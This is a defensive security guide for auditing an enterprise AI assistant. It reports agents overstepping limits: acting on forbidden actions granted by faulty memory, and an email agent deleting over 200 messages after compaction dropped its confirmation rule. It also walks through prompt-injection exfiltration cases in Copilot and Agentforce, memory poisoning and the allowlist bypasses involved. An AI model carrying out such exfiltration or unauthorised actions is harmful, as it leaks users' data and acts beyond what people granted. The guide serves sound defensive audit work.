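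Wrong permissions at the source often go unnoticed until a firm deploys an assistant. A manager may have mistakenly shared a salary list with the whole company years ago, in a folder that nobody opens. An assistant that searches by meaning will find the list on the first question about pay, and every access check will pass. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 report that Microsoft Copilot customers had discovered it could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails. Overly broad permissions at the source can have this effect. Before launch, the firm can list sensitive files that large groups may open and ask the files' owners whether they intended that access.

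The job that fills the assistant's document store often uses an over-privileged token that can read the whole drive. If the job copies the documents without their permissions, the store has no record of who was allowed to read them. To test for this, the auditor can pick 20 employees and 50 documents, check each of the 1,000 employee-document pairs for read access in both the source and the store, and investigate every mismatch.

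Some labels will be missing, so the filter needs a safe default. When Liu, Wang and colleagues removed some labels in an experiment, a system that treated a missing label as permission let through 12.5% of the forbidden documents in the test. Treating a missing label as a refusal let none through and made answers to ordinary questions only slightly worse. Wrong labels also let 12.5% through, which no default can prevent.

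Summaries need their own access labels. If a nightly job combines several documents into one summary, Liu's rule lets only people who may read every source read the summary. The job could also write a separate summary for each audience.

For staleness, the auditor can remove a test user's access to a document and repeat the same question until the assistant stops using it. With a nightly copying job and no live check, this could take almost 24 hours. The firm then has to decide whether that is acceptable for someone it dismissed that morning. (Notes the assistant saved before the change may last longer still.)

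A live permission check doesn't update the stored text. Suppose the finance director deletes a salary table from a budget document and then shares the document with the support team. The store still holds the old passage with the table. The live check confirms that a support employee may read the document, so the assistant shows her the salaries. To prevent this, the harness can store a version number with each passage and discard any passage whose document has since changed.

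### Answers that other people see

The checks described so far apply to the person who asks. If the HR manager asks about payroll in a team chat, every check passes, and then the whole team reads the answer. Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* describes this gap in shared workspaces, where agents check access when they retrieve data but nothing checks who will see the output.

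Bhatt and colleagues propose that the system check the permissions of everyone involved before it gives any content to the model. This is participant-aware access control. For an email, it covers all the recipients. For a shared document, it covers everyone who can read it. Liu's study applies the same idea to memory, and without its provisions for special grants and withdrawn items, the rule is

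V ⊆ A

V is the set of people who will see the answer, and A is the set of people allowed to see the item. In the team chat, the junior employee is in V but not in A, so the filter keeps the payroll spreadsheet out of the context. When the system can't identify all the viewers, Liu's version admits only public items to the context.

Applied strictly, the rule would severely hamper the account manager's main task. Customers have no access to the firm's database, so the assistant couldn't use even a customer's own record when drafting a reply to that customer. Bhatt and colleagues therefore let a sender who reviews drafts consent to the use of such content. An agent that sends mail without review must leave it out. They want the sender to consent before the model uses the restricted content, because she may not notice confidential information in a finished draft.

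Staff may approve consent requests out of habit, so the firm could keep these requests rare with a standing rule that lets replies use certain fields from the recipient's own record, such as order dates and delivery status. The assistant would then ask for consent only to use unusual material.

There is little evidence yet of how much the rule hinders everyday work. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning applies a related principle to models trained on a customer's documents, letting people use a model only if they are allowed to read everything it was trained on. The paper doesn't measure how many useful email replies the rule would prevent. Liu's 97.2% doesn't measure this either, because it counts only the facts that every listener was entitled to hear.

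The rule also accounts only for the audience at the time of the answer. Someone who joins the team chat next month can scroll back and read what the assistant said today. In channels whose membership changes often, the assistant could send sensitive answers privately to the person who asked.

### Customer records and other structured data

For a document, the check usually has a yes-or-no answer. A single database query can touch many customers, tables and columns, and the account manager may have rights to only some of them. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates three checks, all made outside the model:

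| Check | What it decides | For the account manager |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whether she may see this customer | Her own customers, but not a colleague's |
| Source | Whether she may use this area of the business's data | Orders, but not profit margins |
| Field | Which details the system must hide | Contact details, but not bank account numbers |

Row-level security can handle the entity check, because each customer is a row. It doesn't hide columns, so the firm also needs column permissions or a restricted view of the table. As with tenants, all three checks use the identity from the login session.

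Access checks have to run before the query does, and before the assistant offers the user a choice of names. If a user asks about "Harris" and the assistant replies "Do you mean Harris Foods or the Harris Bank acquisition?", it has revealed a confidential deal without opening any records.

For many questions, the user is allowed to see only part of the answer. For example, the manager might ask how a customer's orders compare with the firm's margin on them when she is allowed to see only the orders. The assistant can refuse, ask her to narrow the question, or answer the permitted part. A partial answer is usually the most helpful, but only if the assistant says what is missing.

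Row-level security can make totals misleading even when no data leaks. Suppose a manager who may see only a fifth of her firm's customers asks the assistant for the firm's total revenue this year. The database silently restricts the query to her customers and returns their sum. If the assistant presents that sum as the firm's revenue, she may put a badly wrong number in her next report. An auditor can ask the same question from a restricted account and check that the answer specifies which customers it covers.

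## Displayed output, links and automatic web requests

The account manager's browser can send data to a stranger while displaying an answer, even if the answer contains only data she is allowed to see. The assistant's formatted answers can include images, and a browser fetches an image by sending a request to the web address in the answer. Whoever runs the server at that address can read the request, including any data in the address.

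### How displaying an answer sends data

For the firm's assistant, the leak would happen like this:

1. The model writes an answer that includes an image, giving the image's address.
2. A program called a renderer turns the answer into HTML, the language of web pages.
3. The browser finds the image in the HTML and uses DNS to look up the name of the site that holds it.
4. The browser connects to that site and requests the full address.
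5. The site's server records the request in its log.

If a planted instruction led the model to write a customer's details into the address, those details are now in a stranger's log, even though the manager only read the answer. The DNS lookup in step 3 can leak data by itself, as lookups from the AgentCore sandbox could.

Browsers fetch fonts and style sheets (files that set a page's appearance) in the same way. Many chat programs also fetch a link preview, the small title and picture that appear under a web address in a message. Often a server requests the address to make the preview (a server-side fetch), so the request never passes through the reader's browser. An ordinary link can carry data too, but someone has to click it.

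Researchers published the image problem in 2023. According to *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, Microsoft was the first vendor to fix it, and the makers of Claude, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT soon followed. But in October 2025 NVIDIA wrote that its red team was still finding the problem, and ranked it among the three most significant from its assessments of dozens of AI applications. One likely reason is that renderers often display images by default, so each new product has the flaw until someone turns off that default.

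Developers mainly use two controls. A sanitiser is code that removes or disables risky parts of an answer, such as images and scripts. A content security policy (CSP) is a set of rules that a web server sends with a page and the browser enforces. For each kind of content, the rules can list approved sources (an allowlist) and block all others. A page might accept images from two sites, fonts from five, and scripts only from its own server.

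A content security policy (CSP) is a deterministic control, so nothing the model writes can change it. But it governs what the page loads, and generally doesn't restrict which links a user can follow. It also can't block requests that an approved site makes to other servers.

### Three failed controls

#### ForcedLeak

In 2025, the content security policy (CSP) for Salesforce's Agentforce allowed a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired. The Hacker News reports that Noma Security found anyone could buy the domain for as little as $5.

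Noma's demonstration began with an instruction in the description field of a public enquiry form. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, that field accepted up to 42,000 characters, far more than most sales enquiries need. When an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent looked up customer data and put it in the address of an image on the expired domain. The browser fetched the image because the domain was on the list.

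The browser enforced the policy correctly, but the list was out of date. Presumably the domain was safe when someone approved it, and nobody removed it when the registration lapsed.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back the domain and in September announced that Agentforce would enforce an allowlist called Trusted URLs. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that Salesforce replaces any untrusted address with a fixed placeholder before display. The browser then has no image to request, and the user has no link to click. The drawback is that customers have to register the outside sites their agents need, such as feedback forms and knowledge bases, according to Dataconomy's *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma ForcedLeak exploit* (2025).

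#### SearchLeak

SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) was a vulnerability in the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. Varonis discovered it and describes it in *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026). When an employee clicked a link to Microsoft's own site, Copilot opened with an outsider's text filled in as her question. Copilot then searched her mail and put what it found, such as a subject line containing a login code, into the address of an image.

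Copilot's sanitiser turned any HTML in an answer into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. Copilot displays its answers as it writes them, so the browser had already requested the image by then. An employee who checked the finished answer would have seen an image address as plain text.

The CSP should still have blocked the request, since the outsider's site was not on the list. But the list did include Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which has a feature that fetches a picture from any address it receives. The browser sent its request to Bing, which then contacted the outsider's server. EchoLeak had used a Teams service in much the same way.

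Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no reports of active exploitation. Taler recommends sanitising output at the moment it is displayed, and treating any approved site that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible route for leaking data. Such sites are easy to overlook because a company's own search engine seems like the safest site to approve. Approving a single folder instead of the whole site is a partial remedy, but browsers ignore the folder restriction after a redirect.

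#### The HTML preview in Copilot

In autumn 2025, Rehberger noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could display a live preview of HTML it had written. The sanitiser removed image elements from these previews but allowed style sheets, which can also make the browser load pictures and fonts.

That left the CSP as the main barrier, and it varied between the applications that display Copilot's answers, such as SharePoint and Excel on the web. Some allowlists were very long. Embrace The Red describes entries for pre-production systems, for a retired hosting service where customers still controlled some sites, and apparently for employees' personal domains. The rules were looser for fonts than for images, and Rehberger demonstrated leaks through font requests in desktop Word, Word Online and Excel Online.

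The preview was hidden by default, which might have limited the damage. But Copilot could open it without a click, and it did so when the planted text requested it. In the Word demonstration, the user opened a document that someone had shared and typed a greeting, and Copilot sent the contents of an email to an outside server. (Rehberger also combined the flaw with one in Copilot's memory.)

Rehberger reported the flaw, CVE-2026-24299, on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix 20 weeks later, on 5 March 2026. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists it as not exploited. Rehberger advises developers of assistants that run inside other applications to agree with the host on who is responsible for preventing leaks. The safest design for a preview is probably an isolated frame whose own policy blocks every outside request. The preview would then be equally safe in Word, Excel or a browser.

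### SalesBleed and ReLeak

In June 2026, Zenity reported a way around Trusted URLs, called SalesBleed. According to Poireault, the data left through DNS, using techniques that evaded Salesforce's redaction of untrusted addresses. Redaction fails if it misses anything that the program displaying the answer would treat as an address.

三村 (2026) reports in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that an outsider could also use SalesBleed to make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack, a team chat program. Employees may trust a link more if it comes from their own firm's assistant.

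In December, Simonovich disclosed three Copilot chains, together called ReLeak, one of which used Bing again. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) compares this chain, which needed no click, with SearchLeak, which did. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by June, and Cato began reporting the new flaws on 29 July. Either the earlier fix missed part of the problem or a later change brought it back.

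The chain through saved documents did not use the browser. In Cato's tests, Microsoft's servers followed the link containing the data one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. Because the request came from those servers, a CSP on the chat page could not have blocked it.

The remaining chain sent data straight out of Copilot's code sandbox. Antipov notes that Microsoft guaranteed in its documentation these sandboxes had no incoming or outgoing network traffic.

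Cato's researchers directed AI agents to help find these flaws. The agents wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next tests. Auditors can use this method, but it probably also makes such flaws easier for attackers to find.

According to Faisal, Microsoft told customers in its advisory that they didn't need to do anything. Cato complained that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. The complaint seems fair about injection. Microsoft closed each exit within four months of Cato's first report, but others may remain.

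### Comparing the defences

#### Disabling active content

The simplest defence is to display every answer as plain text, with no images or clickable links, so the browser has nothing to fetch. NVIDIA recommends this only as a last resort, because staff lose charts and pictures and have to copy each link by hand.

The firm could keep charts by having its own code draw them from numbers in the answer, without using any outside address. It could also keep headings, bold text and tables, since these don't require outside requests.

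Other programs may turn a plain-text address back into a link. For example, if the manager pastes the answer into a team chat, the chat program may restore the link and fetch a preview. Displaying answers as plain text also doesn't cover documents that the assistant saves.

#### Sanitising at render time

A sanitiser has to run before any part of the answer reaches the page. If the assistant displays answers as it writes them, the sanitiser must check each piece as it arrives and hold back any piece that might be the start of an image until enough text has arrived to check it, which adds a slight delay.

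The sanitiser should also allow only a short list of elements, such as headings and tables, and remove the rest. The sanitiser for Copilot's preview blocked images but allowed style sheets, which can also load content. A list of permitted elements would have excluded style sheets even if nobody had thought to block them.

Most users would notice little difference in the answers with this approach. The remaining risk is that the sanitiser and the browser interpret the same text differently, as happened in EchoLeak. The sanitiser may also remove parts of a sample web page that an employee asks for, unless the interface displays code as text.

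#### Strict allowlists

An allowlist still works when the sanitiser misses something, because the browser enforces it separately. Its weaknesses are expired domains on the list, approved sites that fetch other addresses, and hosting services where anyone can create a site. DNS also needs checking, since a CSP does not reliably prevent lookups.

Administrators do most of the extra work, because they have to review each new site from which a team wants to show pictures and keep its entry up to date. Browsers can run a policy in report-only mode, where they still load content that the policy would block but report it. The firm could test a new list this way for two weeks before enforcing it, so that enforcement breaks fewer legitimate pages.

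A review of the firm's allowlist might look like this:

| Entry | What the auditor finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own image server | It holds logos and charts, and never fetches from other sites | Keep |
| A search engine's whole domain | One feature fetches any address it receives | Remove, or approve only the folder the page needs |
| The site of an old marketing campaign | Nothing uses it, and its registration ends in two months | Remove |
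| Every site on a commercial hosting service | Any of the service's customers can open a site there | Approve only the one site the firm uses |

The auditor should also check that someone will review the list regularly, because an approved domain can expire long after the audit.

#### Showing the full address

NVIDIA suggests making links safer by showing the user the full address before connecting to an outside site, or by making links inactive so that the user has to copy them. Both methods add a step for every link but keep links usable.

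This defence relies on the user to spot encoded customer data in an address, which is difficult when many legitimate addresses contain long strings of letters and numbers. It also does not affect images and fonts, which load without a click.

#### Opening only known public addresses

OpenAI and Google use a different test. According to Embrace The Red, they let the assistant display or visit an address automatically only if it is in a search engine's index of public web addresses. A search engine normally finds addresses without access to the user's conversation, so an indexed address is very unlikely to contain data from that conversation. The check has to compare the full address, because an attacker could otherwise add data to the end of a public one.

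Rehberger considers this worth adopting because it prevents large-scale theft, though it can still leak small amounts. An outsider can learn something from which public address the assistant chooses to open. If the assistant chooses among k addresses that the outsider can monitor, then n automatic requests reveal at most

n × log₂ k bits

leaving aside any information in their timing. With 1,024 addresses, that is 10 bits per request. A six-digit login code takes about 20 bits, so two requests could be enough to reveal one.

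For comparison, an address that the model can write freely might hold 2,000 characters at 6 bits each, so a single request could leak 12,000 bits, or about 250 words of plain text. Under the public-address rule, with the same 1,024 addresses, leaking that much data would take 1,200 requests. Limiting each answer to five automatic requests would cap the leak at 50 bits per answer. A login code could still leak, but copying a customer database would be very slow.

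The rule would be inconvenient at the firm because many useful addresses are not public. Links to internal documents and customer portals would need the user's approval or a separate allowlist. New public pages would fail the check until the search engine had indexed them. The firm also has no web index of its own. If it sent each address to an outside company for checking, that company would receive any data in the address.

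OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is stricter, because when the assistant reads a cached page, the site's owner receives no request at all.

#### What would have worked

The published accounts give a rough idea of which defences would have stopped each leak:

| Case | Plain text only | Sanitising at render time | Strict allowlist in the browser | Known public addresses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Yes | Yes, if it removed outside images | Only without the expired domain | Yes |
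| SearchLeak, and the ReLeak chain through Bing | Yes | Yes, if it removed outside images | Only without Bing's fetching feature | Yes |
| HTML preview in Copilot | Yes | Only if it also covered style sheets | Only if it was strict in every application | Yes, if it covered fonts |
| ReLeak chain through saved documents | No | Only if it also cleaned the documents | No | Only if the background service used it |
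| ReLeak chain through the code sandbox | No | No | No | Only if the sandbox's network enforced it |

The table leaves out SalesBleed because the answers depend on exactly how its DNS requests arose. Showing the full address would not have stopped any of these leaks, since none required clicking a link in the assistant's answer.

The account manager mostly needs text and tables, so the firm can use strict settings. A sensible choice would be a sanitiser that permits only a few elements, a CSP that allows images and fonts only from the firm's own server, and outside links that show their full address. Saved documents and running code need separate controls on the servers that handle them.

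### Checking each application

The firm's staff may read the assistant's output in several programs, each with its own rules for fetching content. The auditor therefore lists every place where the output can appear:

| Where the output appears | What may send a request | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's browser window | The browser | Whether anything loads during or after the answer |
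| A panel inside the firm's customer system | The browser, possibly under the customer system's policy | Whether the panel is as strict as the main window |
| A draft reply in a mail program | The mail program | Whether opening the draft loads outside images |
| A sent email | The recipient's mail program, and security scanners that visit links | Whether the mail tool removes outside images and restricts links before sending |
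| A message in team chat | The chat company's servers | Whether the firm can turn off link previews for the assistant |
| A saved document | Office programs, search indexing and virus scanners | Whether a request arrives when nobody has opened the file |

An image in an outgoing email could send data to a third party when the recipient's mail program loads it. The firm doesn't control that program, so the mail tool has to remove the image before sending the message.

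The auditor can test all of these on the copy of the assistant without persuading the model to do anything:

1. The auditor sets up a test web server and a test domain, and records every web request and DNS lookup that reaches them.
2. A short script replaces the model and produces an answer with a harmless image, font, style sheet and link, each with a different meaningless marker in its address.
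3. The auditor displays the answer in each application, clicks nothing and watches for the markers.
4. The auditor repeats the test on a page with no sanitiser or CSP, where the image, font and style sheet markers should arrive. If they don't, the test itself is faulty.
5. Finally, the auditor clicks the link and notes whether the application showed the full address first.

The script should send its answer in small pieces, as a real model does. If Microsoft's testers had sent the whole answer at once, the sanitiser in SearchLeak might have passed the test.

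It also seems prudent for the auditor to leave the test server running overnight. Cato's delays of up to eight minutes came from only one company's background processing, and some scanners and indexing jobs run only at night.

The auditor needs permission from other companies to test whether their approved sites fetch outside addresses. The sites' public documentation is usually enough to identify features that do this, such as image search or page previews. If the documentation is unclear, the firm can remove the site from the approved list and see whether anyone needs it.

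If the font marker arrives from the panel in the customer system but no marker arrives from the main browser window, the main window's policy is working, and the team that runs the customer system has to tighten the customer system's policy. Until it does, the firm could turn off formatted answers only in the panel. With a bought product such as Copilot, the firm might not be able to change the policy, and would then have to report the flaw to the vendor and turn off the affected feature where the settings allow it.

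## Persistent memory

Most of the leaks described so far ended with the conversation in which they happened. The assistant's memory can carry a stranger's text, or the assistant's own mistake, into conversations months later. Persistent memory is text or records that an agent saves in one session and reads again in another. In the firm's assistant it includes:

- saved facts, such as which customers an account manager looks after
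- records of past tasks, which the assistant may look up when it gets a similar request
- instruction and configuration files, which the harness loads at the start of every session
- the summaries that compaction puts in place of earlier conversation, which the harness reloads when someone resumes a saved conversation

An inventory can easily miss the files and the summaries, because few people think of them as memory.

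### The life of a memory

Suppose that in March the finance director emails an account manager to approve a 10% discount on one order. The customer writes back with thanks for "the discount on our orders". The manager asks the assistant to summarise the thread, and the assistant also saves a note:

| Stage | What happens to the note | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | After reading both emails, the model outputs a request to save a note | An outsider's wording shapes the note |
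| Written | The harness saves "This customer has an approved 10% discount" and cites the director's email | The limit to one order has disappeared |
| Stored | The note stays in the manager's memory | Nobody looks at it |
| Retrieved | In June she asks for a quote, and the harness adds the note to the context | The search checks whether the note is relevant, not whether it is true |
| Acted on | The assistant quotes with the discount and saves a record of the task | A second entry now supports the first |
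| Corrected | In July she says the discount has ended, and the memory system marks the note as replaced | A search may still return the old note |
| Deleted | Someone removes the note | The June task record remains |

The note remains after the March session because the harness keeps it in a separate store. It is a copy, so deleting the email thread doesn't change it. Changing the manager's password doesn't affect it either, since passwords control who can log in, and the harness loads the same notes when she uses the new one.

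Nobody attacked the firm in this example, but an attacker would benefit from the same persistence. If the model obeys a planted instruction once and saves it, the instruction can affect every later session, so a low injection success rate is less reassuring than it would be without persistent memory.

### Two flaws in Copilot's memory

Microsoft added long-term memory to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 and turned it on by default. Johann Rehberger reported on his blog, Embrace The Red, that when a user asked Copilot about a shared document, text in the document could add false facts or standing instructions to Copilot's memory of that user. In one demonstration, Copilot began answering English questions in Mandarin. A document could also make Copilot delete memories, which would let an attacker remove a user's real preferences or hide an earlier change.

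The control on writing to memory failed. Copilot had a tool for saving memories, and apparently nothing outside the model checked whether the user had asked to save anything. The only sign of a change was a small memory-update notice under the user's message. In some tests, the change came one turn later, after the user had answered a harmless question. An auditor should therefore keep watching the memory store after the summary appears.

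Microsoft reported these flaws fixed in December 2025, about three months before it fixed the HTML preview flaw, through which a planted memory could have leaked data repeatedly. Rehberger thinks the memory fix probably consists of model training and filtering of incoming content. If so, it makes bad writes rarer but doesn't rule them out. He recommends that assistants save a memory automatically only when the user's own message clearly asks for it, and otherwise suggest the memory and wait. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026), the official record for his reports, classifies the problem as medium-severity information disclosure, so an administrator searching for memory flaws could easily overlook it.

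The consumer version, Copilot Personal, had a similar weakness. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) is mainly about a link that could steal data with one click. According to United Nations University's *The AI That Ratted Itself Out*, the researchers also found that a web page could write instructions into Copilot's memory when the user asked Copilot to summarize the page. The instructions survived password changes, sign-outs and switches to another device, and users could reliably clear them only by reviewing the memory settings by hand.

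Varonis reported CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) in December 2025. Microsoft published its advisory on 18 August 2026, rating the flaw critical with a score of 8.8 out of 10. Microsoft listed no exploitation and said that it had fully mitigated the flaw and that users didn't need to do anything. The advisory doesn't mention memory, so it's unclear from it whether Microsoft removed any instructions that were already stored. Fixing a flaw that lets bad entries in normally leaves existing entries in place. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* advises users to check their memory entries periodically, which seems worth a few minutes even though nobody is known to have used the flaw.

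Rehberger had separately shown that an uploaded file could write to Copilot Personal's memory, and Microsoft reported that flaw fixed on 6 December 2025. An auditor retesting such a fix should try web pages, emails and tool results as well as the type of content in the original report.

### When a note becomes a permission

The discount note is an example of authorisation laundering, in which an agent treats a saved note as permission that nobody gave. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) measured how often this happens without an attacker.

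In one benchmark, a model reads an invented company's messages and keeps a memory of who may do what. A second model uses that memory, without seeing the messages, to decide whether to act on a request. A hidden ledger holds the true permissions, so ordinary code can score each decision. The requests come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as the amount, so that one is permitted and the other forbidden. Seven models served as the memory writer and two as the second model, on tasks in procurement, cybersecurity and finance.

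In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing system with no authority to approve anything lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The memory writer copies that category into memory, and the agent orders the refreshments.

Let F mean that the memory shows a forbidden action as permitted, and G that the agent carries the action out. Among forbidden requests,

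P(F and G) = P(F) × P(G | F)

When the memory writer kept structured records and updated them one session at a time, the rate of false permissions, P(F), was 25.9% in procurement, 10.5% in cybersecurity and 45.4% in finance. Almost every false permission led to a forbidden action (P(G | F) was 99.0%). When the researchers replaced the faulty memories with exact ones and repeated the same requests, the agents carried out only 1 of 390. Swapping one acting model for the other changed the rate of forbidden actions by less than one percentage point. A firm can't expect a more careful model to catch the error later, because the model receives only a permission that looks valid.

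Most of the false permissions in procurement and finance arose when a colleague or an automated status line repeated an old permission. In generated cases that differed only in the number of repetitions, false permissions appeared for 0.5% of forbidden requests with no repetitions, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four.

In cybersecurity, the usual cause was a failed write. An officer replaced the whole list of permissions, but the writer's update was invalid or too large to save, so the memory kept the old list. For four of the writers, doubling the memory's capacity cut forbidden actions from 12.5% to 1.6%. An auditor can test for this by making a write fail and checking whether the assistant still acts on the old entry.

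An agent's own logs can also lead to false permissions in its memory. In one run, an agent correctly passed a $5,700 coffee order to a person because it had no permission to place it. The memory writer then turned the log entry for that request into a new permission for exactly that order. Over three rounds of such logging, memory writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content. Forbidden actions rose by less than three percentage points. The share of permitted requests that agents carried out fell by 14.3 percentage points, partly because real permissions disappeared from memory.

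### Why knowing the source is not enough

The obvious remedy is provenance, a record of who or what each entry came from. Cerruti and colleagues tested a filter that deletes any permission unless every source it cites has the authority to grant one. The table compares it with other remedies across all three kinds of task:

| How the memory is kept | Forbidden requests carried out | Permitted requests carried out |
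|---|---|---|
| Structured records, updated each session | 23.5% | 93.1% |
| With an instruction to record only what an approver granted | 15.0% | 89.1% |
| With the model extracting changes and code working out the current permissions | 9.3% | 68.6% |
| With the source filter | 7.3% | 53.2% |
| Rebuilt from the full history every three sessions | 4.9% | 95.2% |
| Written once, from the full history | 0.8% | 95.7% |

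The source filter blocked nearly half of the legitimate work because it deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague's message. It also let some false permissions through. In a separate analysis, the researchers gave both agents each of 30 false permissions that had survived the filter. The agents carried out 58 of the 60 forbidden requests, compared with none when they had exact memory.

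Those 30 cases came from nine distinct memories. Every source for all nine was genuine, but the entries' meaning had drifted. Seven of the memories still held permissions that the approver had revoked, and five held inactive permissions. The discount note would pass the same filter, because the finance director did send the email it cites. Provenance can show where an entry came from, but someone still has to check whether the source supports what the entry now says, and whether it still applies.

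Rebuilding the memory looks like the best compromise, though it used up to three times as much input text and its benefit depended on timing. In one set of procurement cases, 2.5% of forbidden requests went through when the rebuild came last, but 48.1% did when two ordinary updates followed it, which was no better than never rebuilding. The instruction to the writer backfired in cybersecurity, where it nearly doubled forbidden actions because more of the writes failed.

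The benchmark's messages are invented and chosen to be difficult, so these rates don't predict how often an office assistant would make the same mistakes. The result after repair, 1 in 390, is stronger evidence because only the memory changed between the two runs.

### Revoked entries that come back

Many memory systems keep a fact after a newer one replaces it and mark the old one as invalid. This is useful for audits and for questions about the past, but only if searches take the mark into account. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee.

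Each system received an old policy that allowed something harmful and a new policy that forbade it. One old policy, for example, allowed staff to send personal data to outside vendors. After an ordinary question, an agent chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The test covered nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials of each combination.

Two set-ups, Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its filter for expired entries turned off, returned both the revoked policy and its replacement to the agent. In both, the revoked policy ranked higher in every scenario, probably because old rules tended to use more absolute wording. The agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials. Rates ranged from 15% to 60% across models, with no clear link to model capability.

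The defences differed greatly in effect, depending on whether they acted before or after the agent read the revoked policy:

| Defence | When it acts | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 43.1% |
| An instruction to disregard outdated facts | After reading | 37.2% |
| A check of the chosen action against current policy | After reading | 18.1% |
| A filter that withholds revoked entries | Before reading | 0 of 1,620 trials |

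The instruction had little effect because the text the agent received didn't show which policy was out of date. The check on actions had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers gave it information about which policies were revoked.

Shen and colleagues also tried a rule that refused dangerous commands at the tool. Agents used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs both with and without the rule. Shen and colleagues conclude that the effective control is the one applied before the agent reads from memory. That seems too general, because this rule didn't cover most of what the agents did. If the firm's customer system refused any discount that finance had not entered, the old note could not lead to an unapproved discount, whatever the search returned.

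A filter also depends on the memory system marking revoked policies. When the policies arrived as ordinary text, mem0, langmem and cognee recorded none of the nine revocations, while Graphiti recorded four and Zep six. Zep doesn't show its marks to the application, so a developer can't filter on them. The researchers built a guard that also looks for contradictory entries and withholds the older one, but on Zep it reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 out of 810. An early version assumed that search results were ordered by age, so it withheld the current policy instead of the revoked one and raised the unsafe rate on one system from 0% to 100%. An auditor should check that every entry has a reliable date.

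The agent's own records can make the filter fail. In a further test on Graphiti, an agent acted on the revoked policy and its decision was stored. The filter then removed the old policy for the next agent but left the decision, which looked current. Even with the filter, the next agent acted unsafely in 71.6% of runs when the application saved every decision directly. That rate was 7.5% when Graphiti's own software chose what to keep, because it stored only 12% of the decisions.

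In another test, three agents shared one unfiltered memory store, and having a second agent review the first agent's action helped little. In 341 of the 354 cases where the first agent had acted unsafely, the reviewing agent, which drew on the same store, also chose the unsafe action.

### Summaries that replace a conversation

Compaction can drop a restriction as well as add a permission that nobody gave. Cerruti and colleagues cite a February 2026 incident in which compaction removed an email agent's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted over 200 messages that its owner had only asked it to review.

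It can also make an outsider's data look like the user's own words, as Fei and colleagues found in Claude Code and Codex. They also proved that no amount of cleverness with the text alone can fully solve this. Let p_L be the chance that a text-only defence accepts a detail, such as an account number, from a genuine record, and p_A the chance that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

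P_L and P_A are the distributions of the text when the record is genuine and when it is forged. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much they differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If an attacker copies the format of a landlord's notice perfectly, the distance is 0, and the defence must accept the forgery as often as the real notice. The assistant therefore needs provenance, although provenance is not sufficient.

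Leaving the attacker's account number out of the summary does not reliably prevent the attacker's transfer. A defence derived 410 sets of banking rules from summaries without the number, and 78 of them still allowed the transfer because they did not restrict the recipient.

In October 2026, OpenAI changed the reviewer that checks Codex's actions so that it attributes summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues rewrote saved summaries to say that the user wanted a payment sent to an attacker's account. The reviewer approved 5 of 33 such payments before the change and none after it.

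They warn that such a filter can fail if conversations pass through a file the agent can edit, where someone could insert or replay a message as the user's. Some harnesses also treat an instruction file that the agent can edit as though the user had written it. Their fix attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message on arrival. The defence then receives all the user's messages in order, or none of them, so an attacker can't drop a cancellation from the list. In 80 test sessions, an agent completed the payment to the attacker's account 33 times when the rules came from the summary. When they came from the user's tagged messages, it tried 34 times and never succeeded. The tests used replayed benchmark sessions, and nobody has yet reported results from a production harness.

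### Controls and how to test them

Since each control misses some kinds of bad entry, the firm needs several:

| Control | In the firm's assistant | What the auditor does on the test copy |
|---|---|---|
| User confirmation | The harness shows the exact note and its source, and saves it only if the manager agrees | Asks for summaries of marked documents and web pages, continues for several turns, and checks the store for unapproved notes |
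| Provenance | Ordinary code records the author, source and date of every entry | Saves a note from an outside email, lets a nightly job summarise it, and checks that the summary still names the outsider |
| Separation | Notes hold facts and preferences. Permissions stay in the systems that enforce them, and instructions stay in files the assistant can't edit | Plants a note granting a discount and checks that the customer system refuses it |
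| Expiry | Every note has an end date or a review date | Moves the clock forward and checks that the note no longer reaches the context |
| Per-user isolation | The login session determines which notes the harness loads | Saves a marker as one user and searches for it as another |
| Review and rollback | Staff can see and delete their notes, and the firm keeps dated copies of the store | Restores an earlier copy and checks that the bad note is gone and older valid ones remain |

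Keeping permissions separate from the assistant's notes probably deserves the most effort. If the discount existed only in the customer database, with the order number and the director's approval, a badly worded note could mislead the manager but could not change a price. The assistant would look up the discount each time, so it would detect when the discount ended. This doesn't work for permissions that exist only in emails. For those, the firm could have the assistant reread the original email or ask a person before relying on the permission.

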